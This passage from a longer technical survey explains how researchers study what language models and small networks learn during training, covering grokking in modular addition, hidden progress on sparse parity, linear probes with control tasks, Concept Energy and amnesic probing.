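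These models had a vocabulary of only 72 words, and their training examples for the task included no sentences on which the rules gave different answers. Ordinary text does include such sentences, so a pretrained language model that uses the nearest noun will make errors that training can correct. When its rule changes, the loss on those sentences should change too, but they may be too rare to affect the average loss noticeably. The components that carry out a task can also change while the score stays the same, as a later section on circuits describes.

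### What behavioural tests can establish

In most of these experiments, researchers identified the models' rules from outputs alone, so the results count against relying on the usual test, but not against behavioural tests in general. A separating test can rule out a specific explanation of a model's success without access to the model's weights. Its main limitation is that someone has to think of the rival rule first, although this is not always necessary. Li and colleagues found the models that used only the first bracket by grouping models with similar outputs.

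If two models give the same answers to everything a person will ever ask, that person has little reason to care how the models compute them. The mechanism matters more when a model will face unfamiliar inputs, or when researchers want to know how an ability developed.

Looking inside a model can mislead too, because a component that helps predict which rule the model follows may not carry out that rule. Li and colleagues found attention heads whose attention depended on whether closing brackets outnumbered opening ones up to that point in the string. Models with these heads usually followed the nesting rule. To test whether the heads carried it out, the researchers made every head attend equally to all earlier tokens. Accuracy on the separating strings fell in models with one type of these heads but rose in models with the more common type, which means that the attention of the more common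 type had been working against the rule.

The same intervention lowered accuracy on the usual test by only 0.6% on average. A researcher who tested the model only on familiar strings might have concluded that the attention patterns hardly mattered.

Other errors come from testing too few examples. Researchers often estimate how well a set of components works on a batch of prompts and report the result without allowing for chance. He et al. applied this method to false claims that a small set of heads could pass a chosen threshold, where the best set fell half a percentage point short. The method accepted the false claim 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000.

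*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that a model can match a proposed algorithm without implementing it. Biderman and colleagues cite work in which two popular interpretation methods gave plausible results even for networks with random weights. So a plausible interpretation is not enough to show that a model has learned the structure the interpretation describes.

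He et al. reduce some of these risks with a procedure that keeps testing a claim until the evidence is strong enough to limit the chance of a false positive to a preset level. In models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, it confirmed 220 of 223 claims that a certain number of heads was enough for a task, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions per claim. The procedure makes narrow claims about components more reliable, but does not by itself show which algorithm those components carry out.

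### Whether explanation requires studying training

In their 2026 position paper, Biderman and colleagues argue that researchers should ask why a model developed a behaviour as well as why it gave a particular answer. They criticise correcting unwanted behaviour after training without finding out where it came from. They propose three signs of progress, each harder than the last: predicting a model's properties before training ends, correcting a run that is going wrong, and designing training to produce chosen properties. Developers can already predict a model's loss fairly well from its size and computing budget, but predicting its abilities is much harder.

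Some engineers think that experiments and benchmarks are enough as long as models keep improving. Biderman and colleagues accept that this approach works, but say that without a theory its successes may not carry over to new settings. Others think neural networks are too complex or too random for a useful theory. Biderman and colleagues reply that statistical theories have succeeded for other random processes, such as those in genetics. They also concede that a curve fitted to past training runs may predict the next one without explaining it.

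The strongest reason to study training is to learn how a model's behaviour originated. Tests on a finished model can show that it uses the nearest noun, but Qin and colleagues had to vary the training data to find out that sentences with inserted clauses affect which rule a model learns. The final model can also mislead researchers about how it developed. Chen's conference talk *Misleading Endpoints* describes an internal property that seems unrelated to performance at the end of training but affects what the model learns near the beginning.

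Researchers can investigate how a finished model produces an answer by changing its components, without any earlier checkpoints. Having checkpoints also does not remove the ambiguity of test scores, since a curve of 100 scores is still behavioural evidence and several mechanisms could produce the same curve. Trott, who largely agrees with the paper, says that studying development is no panacea and favours combining several kinds of evidence.

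Besides the shortage of seeds and checkpoints, another practical difficulty is that the available models are not a representative sample of possible ones. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) attributes this to the particular research or commercial interests that usually determine what developers build, and argues that it makes general conclusions harder to reach but no less important.

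Even when researchers train models from many seeds, they have to decide which differences between the models to explain. Biderman and colleagues note that averaging over seeds treats these differences as noise. If half the models follow the subject rule and half use the nearest noun, their average score on a test that separates the two rules will be 50%, which doesn't describe any of the models.

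## Small models whose solution is known

Nobody has a complete description of how a language model chooses a verb or solves a word problem, so researchers can't measure how much of that computation exists at a given checkpoint. They therefore also train small networks on artificial tasks, such as arithmetic with a limited set of numbers. Every input has a known correct answer, and some of the methods the networks learn are simple enough to write as a formula. Once researchers have found the method a trained network uses, they can go back to earlier checkpoints and measure how far it had developed while the test score was still flat.

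### A delayed jump in modular addition

Modular addition wraps round like the hours on a clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. The answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number P. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on this task with P = 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. Training lasted 40,000 epochs, or passes through the training pairs.

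The network soon got all the training pairs right, but its accuracy on the test pairs stayed low until about 10,000 epochs, when it climbed steeply to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking. The test score alone doesn't show whether the network found the general solution suddenly or had been building it for thousands of epochs.

To find out, Nanda and colleagues first worked out how the finished network adds. It places each number a on a circle at the angle w × a, where w = 2πk/P. The whole number k, called the frequency, is the number of times the sequence from 0 to P − 1 winds round the circle. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles. The network stores the position of each number as a cosine and a sine, so it combines them with a standard identity:

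cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

A matching identity gives the sine of the sum. The network then gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is 1 when c is correct and lower otherwise.

On a clock with P = 12 and k = 1, each number is worth 30°. The number 10 sits at 300°, with a cosine of 0.5 and a sine of −0.87, and 3 sits at 90°, with a cosine of 0 and a sine of 1. The identity gives a cosine of 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87 for the sum, and the matching one gives a sine of 0.5. These belong to the angle 30°, the position of 1, which is the right answer. However, 2 is close behind with a score of 0.87. Adding the scores from a second frequency increases the lead:

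| Possible answer to 10 + 3 | Score with k = 1 | Score with k = 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 7 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

With P = 113, any single frequency gives the closest wrong answer a score of 0.998. The network used five frequencies, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

Several tests supported this account. A weighted sum of the five cosine scores explained 95% of the variation in the network's outputs. When the researchers kept only the five frequencies in the outputs, the loss fell by 70%, so the rest had only been adding noise. When they instead edited the last layer's activations to remove the ten directions that carry these frequencies, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability. Networks trained from four other seeds used the same method with different frequencies.

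### Measuring the solution before the score moves

A progress measure is a number, computed from a network's internals, that changes gradually as a mechanism forms and can therefore reveal its development before the behaviour changes. Nanda and colleagues defined two:

- Restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies remain in the outputs. It falls as the general solution improves.
- Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when the five frequencies are missing. A network that has memorised its training pairs hardly needs these frequencies, so removing them does little harm. The excluded loss rises as the network comes to rely on the general solution even for pairs it has memorised.

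The two measures divide training into three phases.

| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorising | 0 to 1,400 | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | high | begins to fall | rises |
| Clean-up | 9,400 to 14,000 | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

For 8,000 epochs, the network was building the general solution while its training and test losses were nearly flat. The test score stayed low because the memorised solution, which gives wrong answers for pairs outside the training set, was still affecting the outputs. The score jumped when the network lost the memorised solution.

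The likely cause is weight decay, a common training setting that shrinks all the weights slightly at each step. The general solution can reach the same training loss with smaller weights than memorisation needs, so weight decay favours it. Without weight decay or another method that discourages complicated solutions, the networks did not grok. The amount of data mattered too. Networks trained on 10% or 20% of the pairs had still not generalised after 40,000 epochs, those trained on 30% to 50% grokked, and those trained on 60% or more generalised immediately.

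These measures work only in retrospect, because the researchers needed the finished network to know which five frequencies to track. They also mention a version that doesn't require this knowledge, in which they would remove each of the 56 possible frequencies in turn and take the largest excluded loss, but it still assumes that the network will solve the task with frequencies. Neither version predicts when the jump will come. The networks trained from five different random seeds had all memorised the training pairs by about epoch 1,400, but they completed the later phases at different times.

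### Hidden progress on sparse parity

Progress can also be hidden when there is no fixed training set to memorise. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained networks on new random examples at every step. The task was sparse parity, which resembles the artificial task that Baherwani and colleagues used to study attention. Each example is a list of n values, each +1 or −1, and the answer is the product of the values at k fixed positions, which the network must discover. With n = 50 and k = 3, there are 19,600 possible sets of positions.

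On this task, a network that multiplies only two of the three relevant values is right half the time, the same as guessing, because the third value is equally likely to reverse the sign or leave it unchanged. The error stayed near 50% for most of training, then fell quickly to zero. This looks as if training tries sets of values more or less at random until it finds the right one.

Barak and colleagues found several reasons to reject the idea that the networks learn by random search. A random search sometimes succeeds almost at once, but no network did in a million trials. The time to success also depended mostly on the network's starting weights, and much less on which random examples it received. Widening the network stopped helping beyond a certain size, whereas a random search should get faster with more attempts in parallel.

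The researchers showed mathematically that training can favour the relevant inputs from the first step. In their simplest case, a single unit starts with equal weights on all its inputs. If there are five inputs and two of them matter, the average first update raises the weight on each relevant input by 3/16 of the learning rate and lowers each of the others by 1/16. This difference exists before the network can do any better than chance. It shrinks as the number of inputs (n) and the number that matter (k) grow, so larger problems take longer to learn.

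As a progress measure, Barak and colleagues used the largest change in any weight since the start of training:

weight movement = max |current weight − starting weight|

This measure grew during the plateau, and it distinguished networks learning a real parity from networks trained on noise. Unlike restricted loss, it can be computed without knowing the solution, but it doesn't identify what the network is learning. For a simplified network, the researchers proved that on large problems the error is 49% or higher for almost all of the time before the network succeeds.

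### Rival algorithms for the same addition

A progress measure such as restricted loss depends on a correct description of the solution, and networks may solve the same task in different ways. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) repeated the addition experiment with P = 59. They use the name "Clock" for the method that Nanda and colleagues found, in which the network must multiply the coordinates of one number by those of the other. Attention makes this multiplication possible. Zhong and colleagues also trained a network with fixed attention, which could not multiply in this way but still reached 100% accuracy, by a method they call the "Pizza".

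The Pizza also places the numbers on a circle, but it averages the two points instead of adding their angles. The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre, so the network can read the answer from the line. The scores for an answer c are:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor shrinks the Pizza algorithm's scores when the two numbers are far apart on the circle, so the correct answer stands out less. On the twelve-hour clock with k = 1, the correct answer to 6 + 7 scores 0.97, while the correct answer to 10 + 3 scores only 0.26. For 2 + 8, the points are opposite each other, so their midpoint is at the centre and every answer scores zero. The network compensates by using several circles with different frequencies. Its accuracy fell to 33% when the researchers kept only one circle, and was 91% with three.

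To tell the two methods apart, Zhong and colleagues measured how far the score for the correct answer depends on the difference a − b:

distance irrelevance = average spread of scores among pairs with the same difference / spread among all pairs

The value was 0.17 for the network with fixed attention and 0.85 for the one with ordinary attention. The researchers then trained networks with mixtures of fixed and ordinary attention. As the share of ordinary attention rose, the method changed fairly abruptly from the Pizza to the Clock, and in wider networks it changed at a higher share. Many networks used neither method. Among one-layer networks with perfect test accuracy, only 34% arranged the numbers in circles. Others arranged them along lines or more complex curves, and Zhong and colleagues left analysing those algorithms to later work.

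Other researchers dispute that the two kinds of network reach equal scores through different mechanisms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes both kinds as versions of a single, more abstract algorithm that differ in detail. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice. They examined two models that Zhong and colleagues had released, one of each kind, and looked at the inputs to the first layer of neurons after attention. In both models, the pairs of numbers formed the same flat disc, as the Pizza predicts, and two dimensions accounted for over 99% of the variation.

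Zhong and colleagues mainly measured the outputs and how they respond to changes in the inputs, while Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues mainly measured an intermediate stage. The outputs differ even where the intermediate stages are similar, so part of the disagreement is about how much two computations may differ and still count as the same algorithm. This will be harder to settle for a language model than for a one-layer network that adds numbers below 59.

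### A relational reasoner and a curve nobody could draw

In *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development*, Lam-Muir (2026) used an artificial task closer to verbal reasoning. A small invented world contains people or things connected by relations, and each query follows a chain of relations to an answer. For example, answering "Who is the teacher of Ann's brother?" takes two steps. Because the world is fixed and complete, a program can compute every answer and check that no test query appeared in training.

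Lam-Muir trained two transformers with 30 million parameters on the same world. One received queries as strings of arbitrary symbols and the other as English-like sentences. Each model moved on to longer chains when its accuracy on new queries exceeded 95%.

| Steps in the query | Epochs needed with symbols | Epochs needed with sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 70 | 13,055 |
| 4 | 6 | 8 |
| 5 | 1,099 | more than 6,400 (unfinished) |

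Three-step queries took 187 times as long in sentences as in symbols. The two formats differ in vocabulary, grammar, word order and length, so the experiment doesn't show which of these matters. The experiment also used only one model per format, and the studies of random seeds described earlier are a reason not to rely on the exact ratio.

In the next row, the sentence model trained on three-step queries for 13,055 epochs. During that stage it never got more than 3 of 40 four-step queries right, and at the end it got none right. It then learned four-step queries in eight epochs. This row is harder to explain from behaviour because the scores fit two explanations. The long stage may have built components that the model reused, or the model may already have been able to follow four steps without showing it.

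Lam-Muir therefore looked for information about the answer inside the models before they could give it. He trained a linear probe on activations from just before the answer, using only queries that the model had not yet answered correctly. There were 40 possible answers.

| | Sentence model | Symbol model |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the trained model | 5.6% | 10.2% |
| Probe on an untrained model | 2.5% | 4.6% |
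| Baseline from answer frequencies | 4.8% | 4.6% |
| Uniform guessing | 2.5% | 2.5% |

The sentence result is weak because the probe scored less than one percentage point above the frequency baseline and never correctly identified 24 of the 40 answers. Its p-value of 0.013 comes from a comparison with shuffled data, where the probe averaged 2.9%, so it doesn't show that the probe beats the 4.8% baseline. The symbol result is more convincing because the probe did more than twice as well as the baseline and better than in any of 1,000 shuffles. It shows that some information about the answer could be decoded, but not that the model used it.

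Lam-Muir found that repeating the probe at successive checkpoints would not have shown whether this information built up during the long stage. A query counted only while the model had not yet answered it correctly, so queries left the measured group because the model had improved on them.

Suppose the group starts with 50 easy queries, on which the probe scores 9%, and 50 hard ones, on which it scores 3%, for an average of 6%. If the model then learns to answer all the easy queries, they leave the group and the average drops to 3%. The curve would fall as if information were disappearing, even if nothing about the hard queries had changed.

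A fixed group of queries would avoid this, but too few queries stayed eligible to form one. Only 55% of the eligible queries were still eligible at the next checkpoint. About 9% left because the model now answered them correctly, so most of the losses had other causes. Lam-Muir required at least two queries for each of the 40 answers, and no such group lasted even from one checkpoint to the next. No query remained eligible throughout the stage. He reported that the question could not be answered with this design, which is different from finding that the information did not develop.

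The same problem can affect studies of ordinary language models that select test items by whether the model answers them correctly. Essential AI's test of self-correction avoided it by using only questions that every checkpoint of a given size had got wrong. This kept the questions the same across those checkpoints, but they may all be unusually hard.

### What carries over to pretraining on ordinary text

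Pretraining differs from the classic grokking experiments in the conditions that produce grokking. Most pretraining text appears only once or a few times, so a model has little chance to fit a small training set perfectly and generalise later. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point to differences in dataset size, weight decay and number of epochs. They conclude that nobody has shown that the quantitative results from grokking experiments transfer to large-scale pretraining.

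Nanda and colleagues' own experiments support this caution. When they trained a small transformer on five-digit addition with new random numbers at every step, the training and test losses fell together, so there was no grokking. Grokking appeared when they limited training to 700 examples. They saw the same pattern on two other tasks, one of which was to continue a repeated sequence.

Sudden improvement also occurred without repeated training examples. When every step used new examples, the loss on five-digit addition still fell in several separate drops as the network learned to produce different digits of the answer. The loss on repeated sequences dropped sharply when the network formed induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and make the token that followed it a more likely prediction. Together with the sparse parity results, this suggests that internal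 progress before a sudden gain is more likely to occur in pretraining than the three phases of grokking, which begin with memorisation.

The closest parallel to grokking in ordinary text comes from Muckatira and colleagues, who found that small language models pass BLiMP pairs containing familiar phrases 100 to 900 training steps (very roughly 10 to 90 million tokens) before pairs with unfamiliar ones. During this delay, attention from the word being tested to the word that determines its form increased in a few heads. The researchers also took the average difference between the activations for acceptable and unacceptable sentences, and tested whether it could distinguish the two in new pairs. It did so increasingly clearly during training for three of the five grammatical phenomena. For one form of subject-verb agreement it stayed close to chance, although the models came to pass most of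 those pairs. These internal changes largely happened as scores improved, so they are not evidence of a long hidden stage like the one in modular addition.

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, make a stronger claim about a much larger model, the 7-billion-parameter OLMoE. They report "local" grokking, in which the loss on a group of training texts levels off and accuracy on related test questions rises later. They did not find a single delayed jump across all tasks. OLMoE sends each token through a few of its many components, called experts. After the loss levelled off, different texts' routes through the experts became more alike, which the researchers interpret as a shift from memorising to shared computation.

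This evidence has several weaknesses. The study used only ten checkpoints. The researchers fine-tuned each one before testing it, and Muckatira and colleagues object that the result may therefore not come from pretraining alone. The researchers also grouped the training texts by when their loss settled and the test questions by when the answers became consistently correct. This grouping makes a plateau in the loss curve and a jump in the accuracy curve likely, whatever the model is doing. Finally, a low loss on a text the model has not yet read is already a form of generalisation, but the researchers count it as memorisation.

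Developers sometimes repeat training text. *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026), a study of reusing data, found that performance rose, declined and then rose again. It compares the second rise to grokking but leaves open whether the two have the same cause.

Natural text can also produce the opposite of grokking. Li and Sreedhar (2026), in *Natural Ungrokking*, trained a model with 11.5 million parameters on web text and tested whether it continued "Sue cried because" with "she" rather than "he". By step 925, it was right on 94% of such held-out items. By step 3,500, it was right on almost none, though it still chose "he" correctly after boys' names. The training text still contained evidence for the rule, and the loss showed no sign of the change. A general preference for "he", which is more common in the text, had overridden the rule.

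The same model trained on simple children's stories, where "she" follows girls' names much more often, kept the rule in all nine runs. Li and Sreedhar also found the rise and fall in the smaller public Pythia models. Final scores tended to be lower in smaller models, and the collapse no longer occurred at 410 million parameters. In modular addition, every training example fits the general rule, so the rule competes only with memorisation. Ordinary text contains many rival patterns, and one of them can later displace a rule that a small model has learned. Reporting only when the pronoun rule emerged would place it in the first thousand steps and omit its later disappearance.

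## Probes across checkpoints

Even without a formula like the one for modular addition, researchers can choose a property of language in advance, such as a word's part of speech, and measure how well a probe predicts it from the activations at each checkpoint.

### Training a probe

To probe for part of speech, researchers run a checkpoint on sentences in which every word already has a label, such as "noun" or "verb", and record the activations at one layer. The model's own weights stay fixed. A linear probe gives each label a score, which is a weighted sum of the activations h plus a constant:

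score = w · h + b

The probe then converts the scores into probabilities. Suppose h has only two numbers, 2 and −1. If the weights are 1 and 0.5 for "noun" and −1 and −0.5 for "verb", and the constants are zero, the scores are 1.5 for "noun" and −1.5 for "verb". The probability of "noun" is e¹·⁵ / (e¹·⁵ + e⁻¹·⁵), or about 95%.

Researchers train the probe on some of the sentences and measure its accuracy on the rest. They train a new probe for every layer and checkpoint, because the directions that encode a property can change during pretraining. A probe trained on the finished model might fail on an early checkpoint that encodes the same information in different directions.

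### Random labels as a control

High accuracy may owe more to the probe than to the model. Many words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe can do well by recognising each word and memorising its label. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this effect with a control task. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label from the same set of 45 and kept it the same in every sentence. "Keys" might always be a verb, for example, and "the" always an adverb. A probe can learn such labels only by memorising them word by word. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

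selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on random labels

The table shows their results for ELMo, a language model slightly older than BERT.

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

A hidden layer lets a probe combine activations in more complicated ways. Adding one with 1,000 units raised the probe's score by 0.1 points on the real labels and 21.6 on the random ones, so it mainly made the probe better at memorising.

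Selectivity also depends on the activations. Linear probes did slightly better on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which also helps probes learn random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the control for a similar reason. Its method, which prompts the model for the labels instead of training a separate classifier, scored 74% on random labels. That made it the least selective method in the paper by this measure, although another comparison in the paper showed the opposite.

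Selectivity, the probe's accuracy on real labels minus its accuracy on random ones, can change between checkpoints even if the property is no easier to read. If accuracy stays at 90% on real labels and falls from 70% to 60% on random ones, selectivity rises from 20 to 30 percentage points.

Selectivity also depends on how researchers assign the random labels. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffled whole sequences of labels between inputs, so the probe had no fixed label to memorise for each word. On a parity task, its control probes stayed within 0.2 points of 50% accuracy, while the real ones reached almost 100%. That selectivity of about 50 points is not comparable with ELMo's 26. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes a different measure, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. The number is higher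 when a probe needs a lot of data or a complicated rule, and it depends less on the probe's settings.

### What became readable first

In an early study, *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA*, Saphra and Lopez (2018) trained an LSTM, a type of network that reads text one word at a time and was common before transformers. Scores from ordinary probes barely changed while the model's predictions improved considerably, so Saphra and Lopez concluded that such probes were ineffective for studying how a model learns.

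They instead compared the language model with separate networks trained to predict a label for the next word. One network predicted the word's part of speech, and another predicted its topic, meaning which of 100 Wikipedia articles it came from. They made the comparison with SVCCA, which finds a weighted sum of each network's activations such that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible on the same text. Two language models trained with different seeds reached a correlation of only about 0.64, which served as a practical ceiling.

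The language model came to resemble the part-of-speech network early. Its similarity to the topic network was lower and took longest to settle. That similarity rose over time but stayed below the model's similarity to a network trained on shuffled topic labels. Saphra and Lopez suggest that the model had at first discarded the wider context that reveals a topic.

In *Probing Across Time*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) used a much wider range of tests. They repeated the pretraining of the 125-million-parameter RoBERTa and saved about 62 checkpoints over a million steps.

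| Tested knowledge | Source of the score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech, phrases, names, grammatical links | trained linear probes | 97% of best score within 20% of training |
| BLiMP | model's outputs | 97% of best score within 36% of training |
| Facts and common sense | model's outputs | mostly needed over half of training to reach 97% |
| Reasoning | model's outputs | often no lasting improvement |

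In this study, 20% of training is about 25 billion tokens. The paper also describes this result as 97% of the improvement, a stricter standard, but its definition uses the best score. The loss began to level off at 50,000 steps, or 5% of training, so the model was still gaining factual knowledge long after that point. The order of learning was broadly the same when the researchers pretrained on only Wikipedia, news or stories, although the choice of text strongly affected the factual scores.

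The reasoning tests included "When comparing a 23, a 38 and a 31 year old, the ___ is oldest", with "first", "second" and "third" as options. RoBERTa improved slightly on these, but stayed at chance when comparing the sizes of objects. Its score on opposites rose, fell and rose again. The untrained model scored higher than any later checkpoint at choosing between words such as "always" and "never", so a threshold of 97% of the best score would date this ability to before training.

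Only the first row of the table comes from trained probes. The study shows that information about grammar could be read from the model early in pretraining. The reasoning tests required the model to produce the answer, so they do not show that the information needed for reasoning was absent. RoBERTa might have held some of that information without being able to use it. It is also a small model, and the reasoning results do not carry over to larger ones.

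In a pilot test, Liu and colleagues tried more complex probes on an untrained RoBERTa. These did much better than linear probes, and in some cases scored almost as high as they would at any point in training. A probe that succeeds before training cannot show what the model learns later. Such early success may also explain the flat curves Saphra and Lopez saw, since their probes were not linear either.

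*The Rediscovery Hypothesis* (Nikoulina, Tezekbayev and colleagues, 2021) found a similar order in a RoBERTa model trained on a smaller set of Wikipedia text. Probes for parts of speech and sentence structure came close to their best scores after 30 to 60 passes through the data. Probes for named entities and semantic roles, such as who did what to whom, kept improving after that.

### Concept Energy

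A probe can show that a property is readable at some checkpoint, but not whether predicting the next token depends on the directions that carry it. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) introduced a measure called Concept Energy to address this. They tracked 12 concepts in the 410-million and 1-billion-parameter Pythia models at 19 checkpoints from step 1 to step 143,000, with the number of steps roughly doubling from one checkpoint to the next.

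| Kind | Concepts |
|---|---|
| Word statistics | a token's log-probability alone, after one token and after two; what the first and second preceding tokens each add |
| Grammar | part of speech; grammatical relation to another word; distance to that word; depth in the sentence's structure |
| Meaning | type of named entity; broad class of noun; broad class of verb |

The researchers trained three real and three control probes for each concept, layer and checkpoint, or almost 33,000 for the smaller model alone. By the end of training, probes on the larger model predicted a token's log-probability given the two tokens before it fairly well, with an R² of 0.76. But R² was only 0.18 for the part added by the earlier of those two tokens, so most of what the probes seemed to find about three-token sequences was information about shorter ones.

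To calculate Concept Energy, the researchers first compute the gradient of the next-token loss with respect to the activations at one layer. In the smaller model, this is a list of 1,024 numbers. Each gives the rate at which the loss would change if one activation increased slightly. The probe's weights supply the directions that distinguish the labels. For 16 parts of speech there are 15 directions, because adding the same amount to all 16 scores leaves the probabilities unchanged. The researchers then calculate how much of the gradient lies in these directions, over several thousand predictions:

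share = squared length of the gradients within the concept's directions / their total squared length

Fifteen random directions would capture 15/1,024 of the total on average, or about 1.5%. The next step compares the actual share with this baseline, and the last subtracts the result for a control probe trained on random labels:

engagement = log₂ [share / (number of directions / number of activations)]

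Concept Energy = engagement for the real probe − engagement for the control probe

Suppose the directions for part of speech capture 11.7% of the total, which is eight times the baseline. Their engagement is then 3. If the control directions capture 2.9%, or twice the baseline, their engagement is 1 and Concept Energy is 2. The measured values of Concept Energy were usually much smaller. From step 64 onwards, the median for part of speech in the smaller model was 0.38, so the real directions captured about 1.3 times as much as the control directions.

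High Concept Energy shows that the loss is sensitive to a concept's directions, but not that training is making the concept easier for a probe to read. Concept Energy squares the gradients, which removes their signs, so it can be high even when the gradients point one way for half the tokens and the opposite way for the rest, and average to zero. These opposing gradients could be separating nouns from verbs, or they could be noise.

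### Whether the loss responds first

Wang and colleagues expected the loss to become sensitive to a concept before the concept became much easier for a probe to read. They dated the change in readability to the interval in which selectivity rose fastest on a logarithmic scale of training steps, and they dated Concept Energy to its first clear peak. They averaged each date over the layers and treated two dates as simultaneous if they were less than half a checkpoint interval apart.

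By these definitions, energy came first for 11 of the 12 concepts in the smaller model and 9 in the larger one. However, about 45% of the energy curves for individual layers had more than one peak, and the result changes if a different event represents the whole curve:

| Event that dates Concept Energy | Smaller model: earlier / same / later | Larger model: earlier / same / later |
|---|---|---|
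| First clear peak | 11 / 1 / 0 | 9 / 2 / 1 |
| Highest peak | 8 / 2 / 2 | 7 / 3 / 2 |
| Half of the total positive energy reached | 4 / 5 / 3 | 4 / 5 / 3 |

The first peak in energy is a suitable measure of when the loss first responds to a concept, but it tends to give an early date because it ignores everything that follows. The point when energy reaches half of its total tends to give a later date, because some concepts keep high energy long after they become readable. The results support the claim that the loss responds early to most of these concepts, but not the broader claim that most of the response comes before readability improves.

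The length of the lead also varied widely. In the smaller model, the rise in readability came at 1.5 times the step number of the energy peak for grammatical relations, and at almost 60 times for classes of verb. The ratio for verb classes fell to 28 when the researchers trained the probes without first subtracting the average activation.

Since both dates come from the same probes, errors in the probes could affect both. The researchers therefore fitted separate probes to two halves of the data, and the dates still coincided. But they did this only for part of speech in the smaller model, the one concept in that model for which energy had not come first.

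For subject-verb agreement, Wang and colleagues also compared both dates with behaviour. Their probe used the smaller model's activations at the last token before a verb to predict whether the verb would be singular or plural. They measured behaviour by the model's average score on six BLiMP paradigms.

| Event | Step | Tokens read |
|---|---|---|
| Selectivity rises fastest | 297 | 0.6 billion |
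| Concept Energy first peaks | 357 | 0.7 billion |
| BLiMP score rises fastest | 1,414 | 3.0 billion |

The first two dates are close enough to treat as simultaneous. The third is the logarithmic midpoint between the checkpoints at steps 1,000 and 2,000. The grammatical number of the coming verb therefore seems to have become readable well before the model's choices improved.

But part of the early signal may have come from the word just before the verb rather than from the subject. Each of the probe's sentences had at least one noun between subject and verb that differed from the subject in number, as in "The keys to the cabinet are old", so a singular noun just before the verb suggested that the verb would be plural. A baseline that used only the last token before the verb was right 84.7% of the time, compared with 66.9% for always choosing the more common answer. Random labels do not control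 for this clue, because it is a real pattern in the sentences. The probe reached 93%, clearly above the baseline, only after about 1,000 steps, much closer to when the BLiMP score rose.

Probes can also read a property after it has stopped dominating the model's behaviour. They could still read word frequency accurately at the end of training, long after both models' predictions had moved away from plain word frequencies.

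### Readable information that the model may not use

Wang and colleagues warn that Concept Energy is not evidence that a model uses a concept. A successful probe is not evidence of use either, including the one that found traces of answers in the relational reasoner. To test for use, researchers have to remove the information, as Lasri and colleagues did with grammatical number in BERT.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, applied this kind of test to six properties. They trained a linear probe on BERT's activations, removed the directions it used, and trained another probe on what was left. They repeated this until a new probe did hardly better than always guessing the most common label. They then measured how well BERT could still predict words. Since removing any directions can hurt its predictions, they also removed the same number of random directions for comparison.

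| Property | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Directions removed | Word accuracy before → after | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76% (11%) | 738 | 94.1% → 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92% (32%) | 264 | 94.1% → 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 94% (86%) | 133 | 94.0% → 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85% (59%) | 36 | 94.0% → 94.2% | 93.8% |

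A probe could detect fairly well whether a word started a phrase, but removing that information did not harm word prediction. Removing part of speech did far more damage than removing random directions, which is good evidence that BERT used it. The result for grammatical relations is much less informative, because removing them meant deleting 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations, and that destroys nearly everything whichever directions are chosen. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the damage from removal was only about 0.09, though six is a small sample.

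The test's conditions also matter. Word accuracy started at 94% because BERT could see the word it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in pretraining, accuracy started at 57.7%. Removing information about phrase starts lowered it to 56.9%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.5%, so the information may have had a small effect. They removed it from the last layer, and suggest that BERT may process phrase boundaries in earlier layers.

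Nikoulina and colleagues offer another reason why some removals do more damage than others. They measure how much a set of labels reveals about a text by

ρ = entropy of the labels / entropy of the text

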